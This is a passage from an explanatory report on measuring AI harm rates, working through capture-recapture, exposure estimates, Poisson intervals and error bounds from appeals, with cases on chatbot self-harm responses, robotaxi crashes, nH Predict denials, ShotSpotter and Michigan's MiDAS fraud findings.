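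A later record supports the lower figures. The Kosovo Memory Book, a name-by-name list that Manrique-Vallier and colleagues treat as a rare case of nearly complete information, has 13,517 deaths for the whole war, so an estimate of 16,941 civilian deaths in three months is almost certainly too high. Outsiders seldom have such a list to check against, and Kosovo's came out 15 years after the war.

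### Whether the method suits AI incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues merged AI incidents from three databases, so an analyst could sort them into the seven cells and fit a log-linear model. The result would not be a credible estimate of the total number of AI harms.

The first obstacle is that the databases rely largely on the same news stories. Suppose AI systems cause 2,000 harms, of which 200 make the news, and each of the three databases picks up a random half of those 200. Each of the seven cells will contain 25 incidents on average. Every model will fit well and estimate that 25 incidents are missing, for a total of 200. The analyst has correctly estimated how many harms made the news but missed the other 1,800, and adding a fourth database that draws on the news would not help.

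The problem is milder for protest deaths in Sudan. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* used three lists, two of which drew on social media. The researchers could model the resulting dependence for part of the period, but they warned that perhaps none of the lists covered deaths in small towns and remote areas. Lists of AI harms might likewise all miss private harms that the victim cannot recognise, such as a loan refusal caused by a faulty score.

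An estimate from the databases could still help with part of r. In the example, the databases together contain 175 of the 200 harms in the news, or 88%. If the analyst knew from some other source that 10% of harms make the news, r would be 0.88 × 0.10, or about 9%. The 10% is harder to find, and comparing news databases won't provide it.

Matching incidents across lists is another obstacle. The Gaza and Peru studies matched the names of the dead, but an AI incident may have no named victim, an uncertain date and a description that fits several other events. Missed matches would raise the estimate, the shared news sources would lower it, and it is hard to say which error would be larger.

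Capture-recapture would work better with sources that learn of harms in different ways and record details that identify each case.

| Harm | Possible sources | Details to match | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi crashes with injuries | Company reports to the regulator; ambulance records | Time and place | Serious crashes are likely to be on both lists |
| Wrongly refused insurance claims | Complaints to the regulator; hospital billing records | Claim number | Neither covers patients who gave up before treatment |
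| Police stops after a false face match | Police complaints body; legal advice centres | Name, date and place | Many people never report a short stop |
| Wrongly stopped welfare payments | Ombudsman's files; debt advisers' records | Name and date of birth | Advisers may help clients to complain |

Ambulance crews, for instance, go to a crash whether or not the company reports it. Police records would be a worse choice if the company learns of some crashes from the police, or the police learn of some from the company.

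These sources contain private information, so outsiders usually need an agreement with whoever holds it. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues had to make one with Peru's ombudsman because the public version of the commission's data omitted victims' names. A regulator or hospital could also match the records itself and publish only the seven counts and its linking rules. Splitting the counts by severity would help too, but too many groups would leave some cells empty and make the estimates unstable.

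## Estimating how much a system is used

Capture-recapture can estimate the total number of errors from incomplete lists, but calculating an error rate also requires the exposure, E, which is how much the system was used. For example, 360 claims wrongly refused by an insurer's AI system would be 3.6% of 10,000 decisions but 0.036% of a million. Operators usually know E but rarely publish it, so outsiders have to estimate it from figures released for other purposes.

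### Choosing what to count

To compare how often two chatbots gave dangerous replies in the same week, an analyst can divide each chatbot's count of those replies by its number of users, conversations or messages. The choice can change which chatbot has the higher rate.

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a dangerous reply | 100 | 200 |
| Users | 1 million | 5 million |
| Conversations | 20 million | 10 million |
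| Dangerous conversations per million users | 100 | 40 |
| Dangerous conversations per million conversations | 5 | 20 |

App A, a companion that people talk to all day, has a higher error rate per user than App B, an assistant that people consult now and then, but a lower error rate per conversation. A parent deciding whether a child should have either app needs the per-user rate, while an engineer comparing the two models needs the per-conversation rate, preferably for difficult conversations only.

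Two problems can look equally common when counted by users but not when counted by messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports signs of suicidal planning and signs of emotional reliance on the chatbot each among about 0.15% of weekly users, but suicidal thoughts in 0.05% of messages and emotional reliance in 0.03%. Part of that gap may come from definitions, because the message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs.

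Counting irrelevant uses also distorts the rate. For example, an insurer that includes approved claims in E will report a lower rate of wrongful refusals without making any fewer. The unit also has to mean the same thing throughout, which "strike" did not in the coalition's figures for the campaign against ISIS.

When estimating exposure, Mengesha and colleagues place the most confidence in a direct figure from an authoritative source, then in a combination of partial sources, such as a census and a survey, and then in a range from experts. They publish no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

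The researchers could not calculate a usable rate for wrongful arrests that followed a mistaken face match in the US. Seven federal agencies had made about 60,000 facial recognition searches by April 2023, but nobody has a full count for state and local police, who make most of the searches. The researchers instead used the share of cities whose police use the technology, which was 20% in a 2020 sample and perhaps 27% by 2024. That share is a weak proxy for E because it stays the same when a police force doubles its searches.

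### Chatbots and self-harm

Their main case study has better data. It begins with a "monitoring question", which specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, the harmful event and the period. They consider conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and ask in how many of these each calendar year the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

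Incident databases could not be used to answer this question. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, both suicides, and 12 for 2025. Two of the 2025 entries described widespread problems rather than single events, which raised that year's count to between 10,014 and 110,025. The OECD monitor had only one case from 2024 and three individual cases from 2025.

They therefore started from the number of users. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. Roughly 18% were in the US, or 153 million in December 2025. ChatGPT's share of traffic to the main chatbots fell from about 75% to about 60% over the two years, so the researchers scaled the numbers up to include its competitors. They estimated that the US had 34 million weekly chatbot users at the start of 2024 and 243 million at the end of 2025.

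They then applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% to every chatbot and every week to estimate about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. These totals actually count user-weeks, so a user who has five relevant conversations in one week counts once, and a user whose conversation lasts three weeks counts three times.

Estimating the harm requires the share of these conversations in which the chatbot responded badly. This share comes from OpenAI's test scores for successive models: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The table splits up 2025 on the assumption that the number of users grew steadily through the year.

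| Period | Relevant conversations | Share with undesired responses | Conversations with undesired responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January to July 2025 | 5.4 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August and September 2025 | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October to December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |
| 2025 as a whole | 12 million | 33% | 4 million |

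Harm grew about 1.7-fold and exposure grew threefold, so the rate fell to about 56% of its former level. Mengesha and colleagues call this trajectory "mitigating", with medium confidence.

The trouble is that they calculated harm from exposure and then divided by exposure again. If eᵢ is the number of relevant conversations in month i and qᵢ the assumed share with undesired responses, then

harm rate = Σ eᵢqᵢ / Σ eᵢ,

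which is a weighted average of the assumed shares. For 2024 it is 60% however many people used chatbots. If OpenAI's 0.15% should have been 1.5%, both years' totals would be ten times as large and the rate would still fall to 0.56. User numbers affect the result only by giving the later months of 2025 more weight. The fall in the rate therefore restates OpenAI's test scores and is not independent evidence that chatbots became safer.

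OpenAI also warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, because it chose test conversations that were likely to draw out bad responses. The totals of 2.4 and 4 million are therefore probably much too high. The trend could be wrong too, because a model can improve a lot on the hardest conversations and only slightly on ordinary ones, or the reverse.

The improvement could be smaller even on OpenAI's own figures. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult self-harm conversations found 52% fewer undesired ones from the October 2025 model than from GPT-4o, the earlier default. OpenAI's automated test put undesired responses at 9% for the October model and 23% for the one before it. If the 9% figure and the clinicians' comparison are both right, GPT-4o's share was about 19%, not 60%. The overall rate would then fall only to about 0.86 times its 2024 level, and the number of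 bad conversations would grow by a factor of 2.6. This estimate is crude because it combines two different tests, but it shows how much the result depends on the 60% figure. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI reported some results only as charts or relative changes, and none for models before GPT-4o.

They also ran a simulation, which gave a 59% probability to "mitigating", 10% to "escalating" (more use and a higher rate) and 32% to no clear classification. It treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although an error in the number of users would affect both equally and cancel out. The probabilities therefore reflect little of the main uncertainty, which is in the test scores.

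Anyone can use ChatGPT, unlike an insurer's model, so outsiders could check the scores by running the same test conversations every few months. They would still need the company's data or a survey of users to find out how often real conversations resemble the test.

### Intervals for rare events

The individual cases in the databases do not depend on OpenAI's scores, but there are very few of them. Suppose harms occur independently of each other, at a constant rate of λ per use. The number of harms in E uses then follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ = λE, and the probability of exactly k harms is

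e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!.

The 95% interval for μ excludes values so low that the probability of a count of k or more is below 2.5%, and values so high that the probability of a count of k or fewer is below 2.5%. Dividing both ends by E gives an interval for the rate.

| Harms counted | 95% interval for the expected number | Upper end / lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 9.4 |
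| 14 | 7.7 to 23.5 | 3.1 |
| 24 | 15.4 to 35.7 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 1.5 |

The AI Incident Database had two individual cases of chatbot-related self-harm in 2024 and six in 2025. Since chatbot use also tripled, the rate of recorded cases did not change. But the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.2 to 10, so the counts are compatible with anything from a fivefold fall to a tenfold rise. More press attention in 2025 may also have raised the share of cases that became public.

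A count of zero needs slightly different treatment, because the only question is how high the rate could be. If the probability of harm is p per use, the probability of no harm in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

Under the rule of three, no harms in 1,000 uses gives a 95% upper limit on the harm rate of about 3 in 1,000. The Western Australian police reported no wrongful arrests from 292 alerts, so the upper limit on their rate of wrongful arrests is about 1% of alerts.

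The rule of three assumes that the analyst would have heard of any harm. If the analyst hears of only a fraction r of harms, the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 3 / n to 3 / (r × n), where n is the number of uses. With r at 10%, no recorded harms in 1,000 uses is compatible with a rate as high as 3%.

All these intervals are too narrow if harms come in clusters. A faulty update could make an insurer's system refuse hundreds of valid claims in an afternoon, and those refusals are closer to one event than to hundreds of independent ones. The intervals also treat E as exactly known.

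### Automated vehicles

Outsiders have much better data on automated cars. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) orders certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The order covers any crash that involves a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, a hospital admission, a death or certain property damage. It also applies, with different thresholds, to driver-assistance systems that a human has to supervise.

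Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reports on automated driving in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The order's data don't include total mileage, so they estimated it. For 2024, they interpolated between an industry association's running totals and got 57 million miles. For 2025, they scaled up the mileage of Waymo, the largest operator, and got 187 million. By these estimates, reports fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

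The weak point of the estimate is how it scales Waymo's mileage up to the whole industry. Waymo had driven about 170 million miles in all by the end of 2025, and the estimate averages two figures for its share of the industry, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports. But treating a share of crashes as a share of miles assumes that Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as everyone else's, which is one of the things a crash rate is supposed to measure. With 49% alone, the 2025 rate would be about 4.4 per million miles, and with 68% alone about 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so it is fairly certain that the rate fell, but not by how much. Random variation adds much less uncertainty, since the Poisson interval for 1,021 reports is only about 6% either side.

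Changes in reporting are another possible explanation. Two companies can report the same crash, and NHTSA revised the order in 2025, so the two years may not cover quite the same crashes. The agency itself is cautious with the data. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) presents its analysis as descriptive statistics and makes no claims about safety.

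#### Waymo

Waymo publishes its own mileage, so nobody has to infer it. Waymo says its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It also says they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, or 841 fewer, and in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with 1,026 expected for human drivers, or about 0.7 and 3.8 per million miles.

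The Poisson interval for 185 crashes is 159 to 214, so luck cannot explain the gap. An error in the human benchmark could shrink the gap, but even if people crashed only half as often as Waymo assumes, Waymo's cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets because motorway driving would be a poor comparison for most city trips. Quartz (2026) reports that the research was peer reviewed, but that analysts see limits in the data, including the cars' restriction to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

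Fatal crashes are too rare to estimate their rate precisely, even with this mileage. If Waymo's cars had never been in a fatal crash, the rate could still be as high as 1.1 per 100 million miles by the rule of three. Showing that it is below 1 per 100 million miles would take 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

#### Tesla

Tesla's robotaxis started in Austin in June 2025 with a human safety monitor in the car. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes by mid-January 2026 over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000 miles. Human drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles, but many never call the police after a minor crash. TechSpot adjusts for this and estimates one crash per 200,000 miles, which implies a 40% probability that a crash is recorded. Tesla's own figure for minor collisions by human drivers is one per 229,000 miles.

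After Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026, its driverless cars had 24 reported crashes in nearly 2 million miles through the end of September, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a blog critical of the company.

| Human baseline | Miles per crash | First 14 crashes, compared with the baseline | 24 driverless crashes, compared with the baseline |
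|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 500,000 | 8.8 times | 6.0 times |
| Tesla's figure for minor collisions | 229,000 | 4.0 times | 2.7 times |
| Police-reported, adjusted for under-reporting | 200,000 | 3.5 times | 2.4 times |

Even the lower ends of the Poisson intervals, 7.7 and 15.4 crashes, are above what any of these baselines predicts. Differences in what gets counted are a bigger worry than chance. Robotaxi operators have to report bumps that a human driver might not mention to anyone. The mileage for the first 14 crashes also seems to include only paid trips, although a robotaxi can crash on its way to a passenger. If a third of the driving was without a passenger, the total was 1.2 million miles and the rate was one crash per 86,000 miles.

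Tesla's fleet looks worse than human drivers on all crashes but better on crashes with injuries, which are harder to exclude by definition. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash with an injury. If that was the only one, the rate is 0.5 per million miles, with an interval of 0.01 to 2.8, which is below Waymo's human benchmark of 3.8. The comparison is rough, because the benchmark includes places other than Austin, and The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* reports that Tesla often limited its service to outlying areas.

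In July 2026, Tesla said its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without a monitor and had "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By Motorhead's count, there had already been six to nine driverless crashes, so Tesla apparently considered none of them notable. If "notable" meant causing an injury, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 7.9 injury crashes per million miles, about twice the human benchmark. Human drivers at the benchmark rate would have a 24% chance of driving the same distance without an injury crash.

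Motorhead argues that robotaxi crashes have grown faster than miles, pointing to a jump from three driverless crashes a month to nine in August. But based on Tesla's mileage, the crash rate appears to have fallen, from 16–24 per million miles (six to nine crashes in the first 380,000 miles) to 9–11 per million (the remaining 15 to 18 crashes in about 1.6 million miles). The drop could easily be chance, but the figures do not show an increase.

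Crashes and miles must also come from the same kind of driving. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish news report from November 2026, counted eight crashes in the first two months of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. Four happened in driverless service at no more than about 8 km/h. The two with injuries happened in faster trials with a test driver, so dividing all eight by the miles driven in service would overstate the service's crash rate.

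Outsiders could not sort Tesla's earlier crashes this way, because for most of a year Tesla was the only operator to withhold every crash description as confidential. It released all 17 descriptions in May 2026, and Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, concluded that most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault.

Far more people use Full Self-Driving (FSD), the driver-assistance system in Tesla's ordinary cars, than use the company's robotaxis. Tesla says that drivers using FSD have about a ninth as many major collisions as human drivers. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) alleges serious statistical problems in Tesla's safety data. Any such comparison has to allow for the mix of roads, because city streets are more complex than motorways. City driving rose from 36% of FSD miles in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in October 2026. A human baseline with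 a different mix could make FSD look safer or less safe than it is.

Redacted reports make it even harder to match crashes to miles. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three more fatal US crashes in which a Tesla was using either FSD or the older Autopilot system. The two systems have different mileages, so an analyst who cannot tell which was on can calculate only a combined rate.

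## Error rates from appeals, reversals and other partial checks

A wrongly refused insurance claim looks just like a rightly refused one until somebody checks it. Outsiders usually learn whether such a decision was right only if a patient appealed, an officer went to look or an agency reopened the file. This selective checking covers only some of the decisions, and those are not a random sample.

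Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, patients appeal 100 of the refusals, and 60 of the appeals succeed. Dividing the successful appeals by all appeals gives an error rate of 60%, and dividing them by all refusals gives 6%. Using 60% as the error rate for all refusals means assuming that the other 900 were wrong just as often, while using 6% means assuming that all 900 were right.

An analyst who makes neither assumption can still calculate bounds, the lowest and highest rates that the data allow. Let c be the share of decisions that someone checks, q the share of those that turn out to be wrong, and u the share of unchecked decisions that are wrong. The overall error rate is cq + (1 − c)u. Since u could be anything from 0 to 1,

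cq ≤ error rate ≤ cq + (1 − c).

In the example, c is 10% and q is 60%, so the error rate is between 6% and 96%. The gap between the bounds is always 1 − c, the share that nobody checked. Unlike a confidence interval, this gap does not shrink as the number of cases grows, so the bounds would be the same with a million refusals and 100,000 appeals.

### Denied nursing care and nH Predict

The US insurer UnitedHealth has a tool, nH Predict, that estimates how long a patient will need nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), eight patients or their representatives allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to cut off care too early, and that the tool has a 90% error rate. They add that only about 0.2% of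 policyholders appeal.

If both figures are right, patients appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180 of those appeals. The share of denials that were wrong could then be anywhere from 0.18%, if only the 180 overturned denials were wrong, to 99.98%, if all but the 20 upheld on appeal were wrong. The 90% figure therefore barely narrows the range of possible error rates for the tool.

The complaint contains little support for either figure. The plaintiffs state the 90% figure only "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe without first-hand knowledge. They do cite a statement at a Senate hearing for a related claim, that more than 80% of refused requests for prior authorisation (the insurer's approval before treatment) are reversed on appeal.

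The plaintiffs took the 0.2% from a study of insurance plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, by the health policy research group KFF. UnitedHealth's patients were instead in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's insurance for older people. AIS Health's *ACA Marketplace Plans Deny Over 16% of In-Network Claims in 2021* (2023) gives the counts behind KFF's figure, 90,599 appeals out of more than 48 million denied claims. Insurers upheld 59% of the appealed denials, so the reversal rate in these data was 41%, less than half the plaintiffs' 90%.

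A newsletter by Potter (2026), *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, gives more relevant figures. In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorisation requests. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. If we take the success rate as 80% for simplicity, between 9.6% and 97.6% of the denials were wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were wrong. These figures cover all insurers and all kinds of treatment, so they are not an estimate for nH Predict, but they suggest that patients appeal far more than 0.2% of Medicare Advantage denials.

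All these bounds are for the false discovery rate, which here is the share of denials that were wrong. Appeals contain almost no information about wrong approvals, because patients have no reason to contest them. The bounds are much lower as a share of all requests. Insurers decided nearly 50 million requests in 2023, so wrong denials were between about 0.6% and 6.2% of all decisions.

#### Reversals and model errors

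UnitedHealth Group's *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025) denies the 90% allegation and says the company lacks the knowledge to confirm figures for the whole market. The company's main defence is that the tool does not decide anything. The Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that acquired the tool's developer, as saying the tool is "not used to make coverage determinations". Optum says it is a guide for planning care and that doctors decide on coverage. The plaintiffs reply that managers told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted number of days and disciplined those who did not.

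If Optum is right, a successful appeal shows at most that a doctor made a mistake. Even if the plaintiffs are right, a reversal does not prove that the prediction was wrong. The patient may have sent in new medical records or become sicker since the denial, or the insurer may have decided that the case was not worth fighting. The plaintiffs themselves allege that UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay when an appeal reaches a federal administrative law judge.

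An unsuccessful appeal does not prove that the denial was right. Glennette Kell, one of the plaintiffs, was in a nursing facility with her leg immobilised when UnitedHealth ended her coverage in September 2023. An independent review organisation reinstated it, then rejected her appeal against a later denial on 10 October, although her lawyers say she still could not walk. An analyst also has to decide whether to count patients or denials, because Kell alone accounts for one reversal and one upheld denial.

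A reversal rate can also be high because it covers only the last stage of a long process. Suppose 1,000 patients appeal and 300 win at the first stage. Of the 700 who lose, 100 go on to a judge and 90 of them win. The judge reversed 90% of the denials that reached a hearing, but only 390 of the 1,000 patients, or 39%, won at either stage. The plaintiffs' figure combines internal appeals with hearings before judges, and they do not say how many cases came from each.

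The lawsuit has not settled any of this. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed. In September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer again and told both sides to propose new deadlines. The court's earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had given the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask to represent all affected patients and had scheduled the case to be ready for trial in December 2027.

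### ShotSpotter alerts in Chicago

Police officers check gunshot detector alerts by going to the scene. ShotSpotter uses microphones around a city to pick up loud bangs, and software and company staff judge which were probably gunshots. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined the alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. Police responded to 50,176 alerts and recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them. They found evidence of a gun-related crime in 4,556 cases, which is 9.1% of all alerts (the figure in the report) or 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome.

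The company, now called SoundThinking, says that its system is 97% accurate, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021). In the Chicago data, police found no evidence for about 90% of alerts, which leaves those alerts unconfirmed but does not show that they were false or disprove the company's figure. A shooter may have driven off before the police arrived, the bullet may have gone into a garden, and a revolver does not eject its cartridge cases. Police would also expect to find nothing if the noise was a firework, so a lack of evidence does not distinguish a real gunshot from a false alert.

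If only evidence of a gun crime confirms an alert, c is 9.1% and q is zero. The share of false alerts is then between 0% and 90.9%, a range that includes the company's 3%. The upper bound could be too low, because officers responding to a firework may happen to find someone with an illegal gun.

Each side's position implies a value for the recording probability, r, which is the chance that police find and record evidence of a crime when the gunfire was real. If false alerts never lead to such evidence, and the alerts without a recorded outcome resemble the rest, the share of alerts that were real gunfire is 10.9% / r.

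| Chance that real gunfire leads to recorded evidence (r) | Real gunfire | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 97% | 3% |
| 25% | 44% | 56% |
| 50% | 22% | 78% |

For the 97% figure to be right in Chicago, police must have found evidence at only about one in nine real shootings. An analyst could test this by checking how often police found evidence at shootings confirmed by another source, such as security cameras. But cameras tend to be in busy places, where bullets are probably more likely to hit something and witnesses more likely to talk, so this sample could overstate how often police find evidence.

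In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, SoundThinking objects that the inspector general audited how police used the tool rather than how well it works, and that the data were incomplete. Both points are fair. PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system* reports that the inspector general's office blamed the gaps on police record-keeping, which it described as "obstructing a meaningful analysis". Because of these gaps, the Chicago data do not support the 97% figure either. The office's narrower conclusion, that the data do not show ShotSpotter to be an effective way of developing evidence of gun crime, does not depend on how many alerts were false, because an officer who finds nothing at a real shooting also has no evidence.

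### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed its own decisions. It had used a computer system, MiDAS, to accuse people of benefit fraud, often with no human involved, and the accusations led to penalties, seized wages and lost tax refunds. When the agency settled a federal lawsuit, it confirmed that it had stopped making fully automated fraud decisions in August 2015 (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017).

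Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the results of a first review by the agency and the US Department of Labor. MiDAS had made 53,633 automated findings of fraud since October 2013. The reviewers re-examined 22,427 of them and concluded that 20,965 (93%) were not fraud. Headlines such as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) presented the 93% as the share of the state's fraud findings that were wrong.

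Here c, the share of findings reviewed, is 42%, so the bounds are informative. The error rate was between 39%, if every unreviewed finding was correct, and 97%, if every one was wrong. Even the lower bound is unacceptably high for a system that imposed penalties without a human decision.

In August 2017 the agency finished a larger review of 62,784 cases from the same period. According to MIRS News Service, the agency had imposed a penalty in each case and the person had not appealed. MiDAS had decided 40,195 of the cases by itself and was involved in some way in the rest. WKAR (2017) reported that the agency reversed about 44,000 of the 62,784 cases, or 70%, and refunded $20.8 million. The two reviews may overlap, so adding their totals could count some cases twice.

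The 70% covers decisions with and without human involvement, but the totals set limits on the rate for the automated ones. Even if the agency reversed all 22,589 other cases, it must also have reversed about 21,400 of the 40,195 automated decisions, or 53%. At the other extreme, all 40,195 could have been wrong.

The second review is unusual because it covered people who had not appealed, whom an appeals-based estimate leaves out. Most of them had been wrongly accused. Some may never have seen or understood the accusation. An analyst who assumed that unappealed findings were correct would have missed about 44,000 errors.

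"Wrong" here means that the agency's reviewers could not support a finding of fraud. In some cases the person may have been overpaid because of an honest mistake, and in others there was no overpayment. Purely procedural reversals seem to have been rare. In the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), only 0.5% of reversals were cases that the state's hearing office had sent back for reconsideration.

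The agency owed a refund in only 13% of the reversed cases in that interim report, often because it had not yet collected any of the penalty. In the first review, 2,571 people were due a total of $5.4 million, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). Refunds don't measure other kinds of harm, such as the criminal charges against 186 people that the state dropped in July 2017.

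### Random checks

A small random sample can be worth more than thousands of appeals. Suppose a regulator draws 400 of an insurer's refusals at random and finds that 40 were wrong. The estimated error rate is 10%, and the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) ≈ 0.03,

or about 3 percentage points either way. The margin is practically the same whether the insurer refused 10,000 claims or 10 million. If the 400 cases were instead the appeals against 10,000 refusals, and 40 of the appeals succeeded, the bounds would be 0.4% and 96.4%.

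A regulator need not throw the appeals away. If patients appeal 12% of denials and win 80% of the time, a random sample is needed only for the other 88%. Suppose that 40 of 400 unappealed denials turn out to be wrong. The overall error rate is then

0.12 × 80% + 0.88 × 10% = 18.4%,

with a margin of about 2.6 points. This is far below the 80% that a headline based on appeals would give, and almost twice the lower bound of 9.6%.

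Missing files reintroduce some uncertainty. If the insurer cannot find 40 of the 400 files, and 36 of the remaining 360 refusals are wrong, the share of wrong refusals in the sample could be anywhere from 9% to 19%, before allowing for sampling error. An insurer could make its error rate look better by losing files that show wrong refusals, so an auditor should count missing files as possible errors.

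Reviewers make mistakes too. Let s be the chance that a reviewer reverses a wrong decision and f the chance that the reviewer reverses a correct one. If a share q of the sample is reversed, the true error rate is

(q − f) / (s − f).

If reviewers reverse 90% of wrong decisions and 5% of correct ones, a reversal rate of 10% corresponds to a true error rate of about 6%. When errors are rare, even a low rate of reversing correct decisions matters, just as a low false positive rate does when few passers-by are on a watchlist. An auditor can estimate both reversal rates by giving the reviewers some cases whose correct answer is already known. Outsiders also need to know who drew the sample and what standard the reviewers applied. This is a problem with the reported accuracy of Lavender, an Israeli military system that marks people as suspected militants, because the figure comes from an internal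 sample.

The nH Predict lawsuit could produce something close to a random check of UnitedHealth's coverage denials. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to identify the staff involved in denying coverage to 300 potential class members, according to *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. If those 300 patients were a random sample and independent doctors reviewed their records, the margin of error would be at most 6 percentage points. The firm expects the material UnitedHealth hands over to stay confidential, so outsiders may see the result only if it comes up in a public filing or at trial.

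### Narrowing the bounds by assumption

Without a random sample, an analyst can narrow the bounds on the error rate only by assuming something about the unchecked decisions. A common assumption is that checked decisions are wrong at least as often as unchecked ones, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal. If c is the share of decisions that were checked and q is the share of those that were wrong, this assumption lowers the upper bound from cq + (1 − c) to q.

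| Decisions | Checked (c) | Found wrong (q) | Bounds without assumptions | If checked decisions are wrong at least as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict denials, plaintiffs' figures | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% to 99.98% | 0.18% to 90% |
| Marketplace denials, 2021 | 0.19% | 41% | 0.08% to 99.9% | 0.08% to 41% |
| Medicare Advantage denials, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 9.6% to 97.6% | 9.6% to 80% |
| MiDAS fraud findings, first review | 42% | 93% | 39% to 97% | 39% to 93% |

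The assumption lowers the upper bound most when few appeals succeed. It cuts the bound for marketplace plans by more than half but hardly changes the one for MiDAS.

The marketplace data contain a little evidence that people appeal the strongest cases first. In 2024 people appealed fewer than 263,000 of about 85 million denied claims, and 34% of the appeals succeeded, according to KFF figures quoted in Likelier's *Claims denials and appeals in ACA marketplace plans in 2024*. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 0.19% to about 0.3%, while the success rate fell from 41% to 34%, which fits this pattern. But the mix of plans and claims also changed, and more than 99% of denials remained unchecked in both years.

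The assumption is less safe for nursing care. The plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth counts on patients being too ill, poor or badly informed to appeal. If so, the people who most needed more care may be the least likely to contest a denial, and denials that are not appealed could be wrong more often than those that are. Gene Lokken, the 91-year-old after whom the case is named, had relatives to appeal for him, and he died while an appeal was pending.

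In Michigan's second review, the agency checked the people who had not appealed and found 70% of the decisions wrong. If we again assume that those who did appeal had been wrongly accused at least as often, the lower bound on the error rate for all the penalties together rises to 70%.

An analyst can also assume a limit on how much the error rates of appealed and unappealed denials differ. If unappealed Medicare Advantage denials are wrong no more often than appealed ones, but at least a quarter as often, their error rate is between 20% and 80%, and the overall rate is between 27% and 80%. The factor of four is a judgement, so it is best to publish results for several values.

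Differences in who files appeals can give firmer limits. A case worker at her hospital appealed on behalf of Darlene Buckner, another of the plaintiffs, and the reviewers approved nursing care the next day. Suppose one hospital's case workers appeal 80% of all denials and win 30% of the time, while patients at a second hospital have to file their own appeals, contest 5% of denials and win 80% of the time.

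| | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with case workers | 80% | 30% | 24% to 44% |
| Hospital without case workers | 5% | 80% | 4% to 99% |

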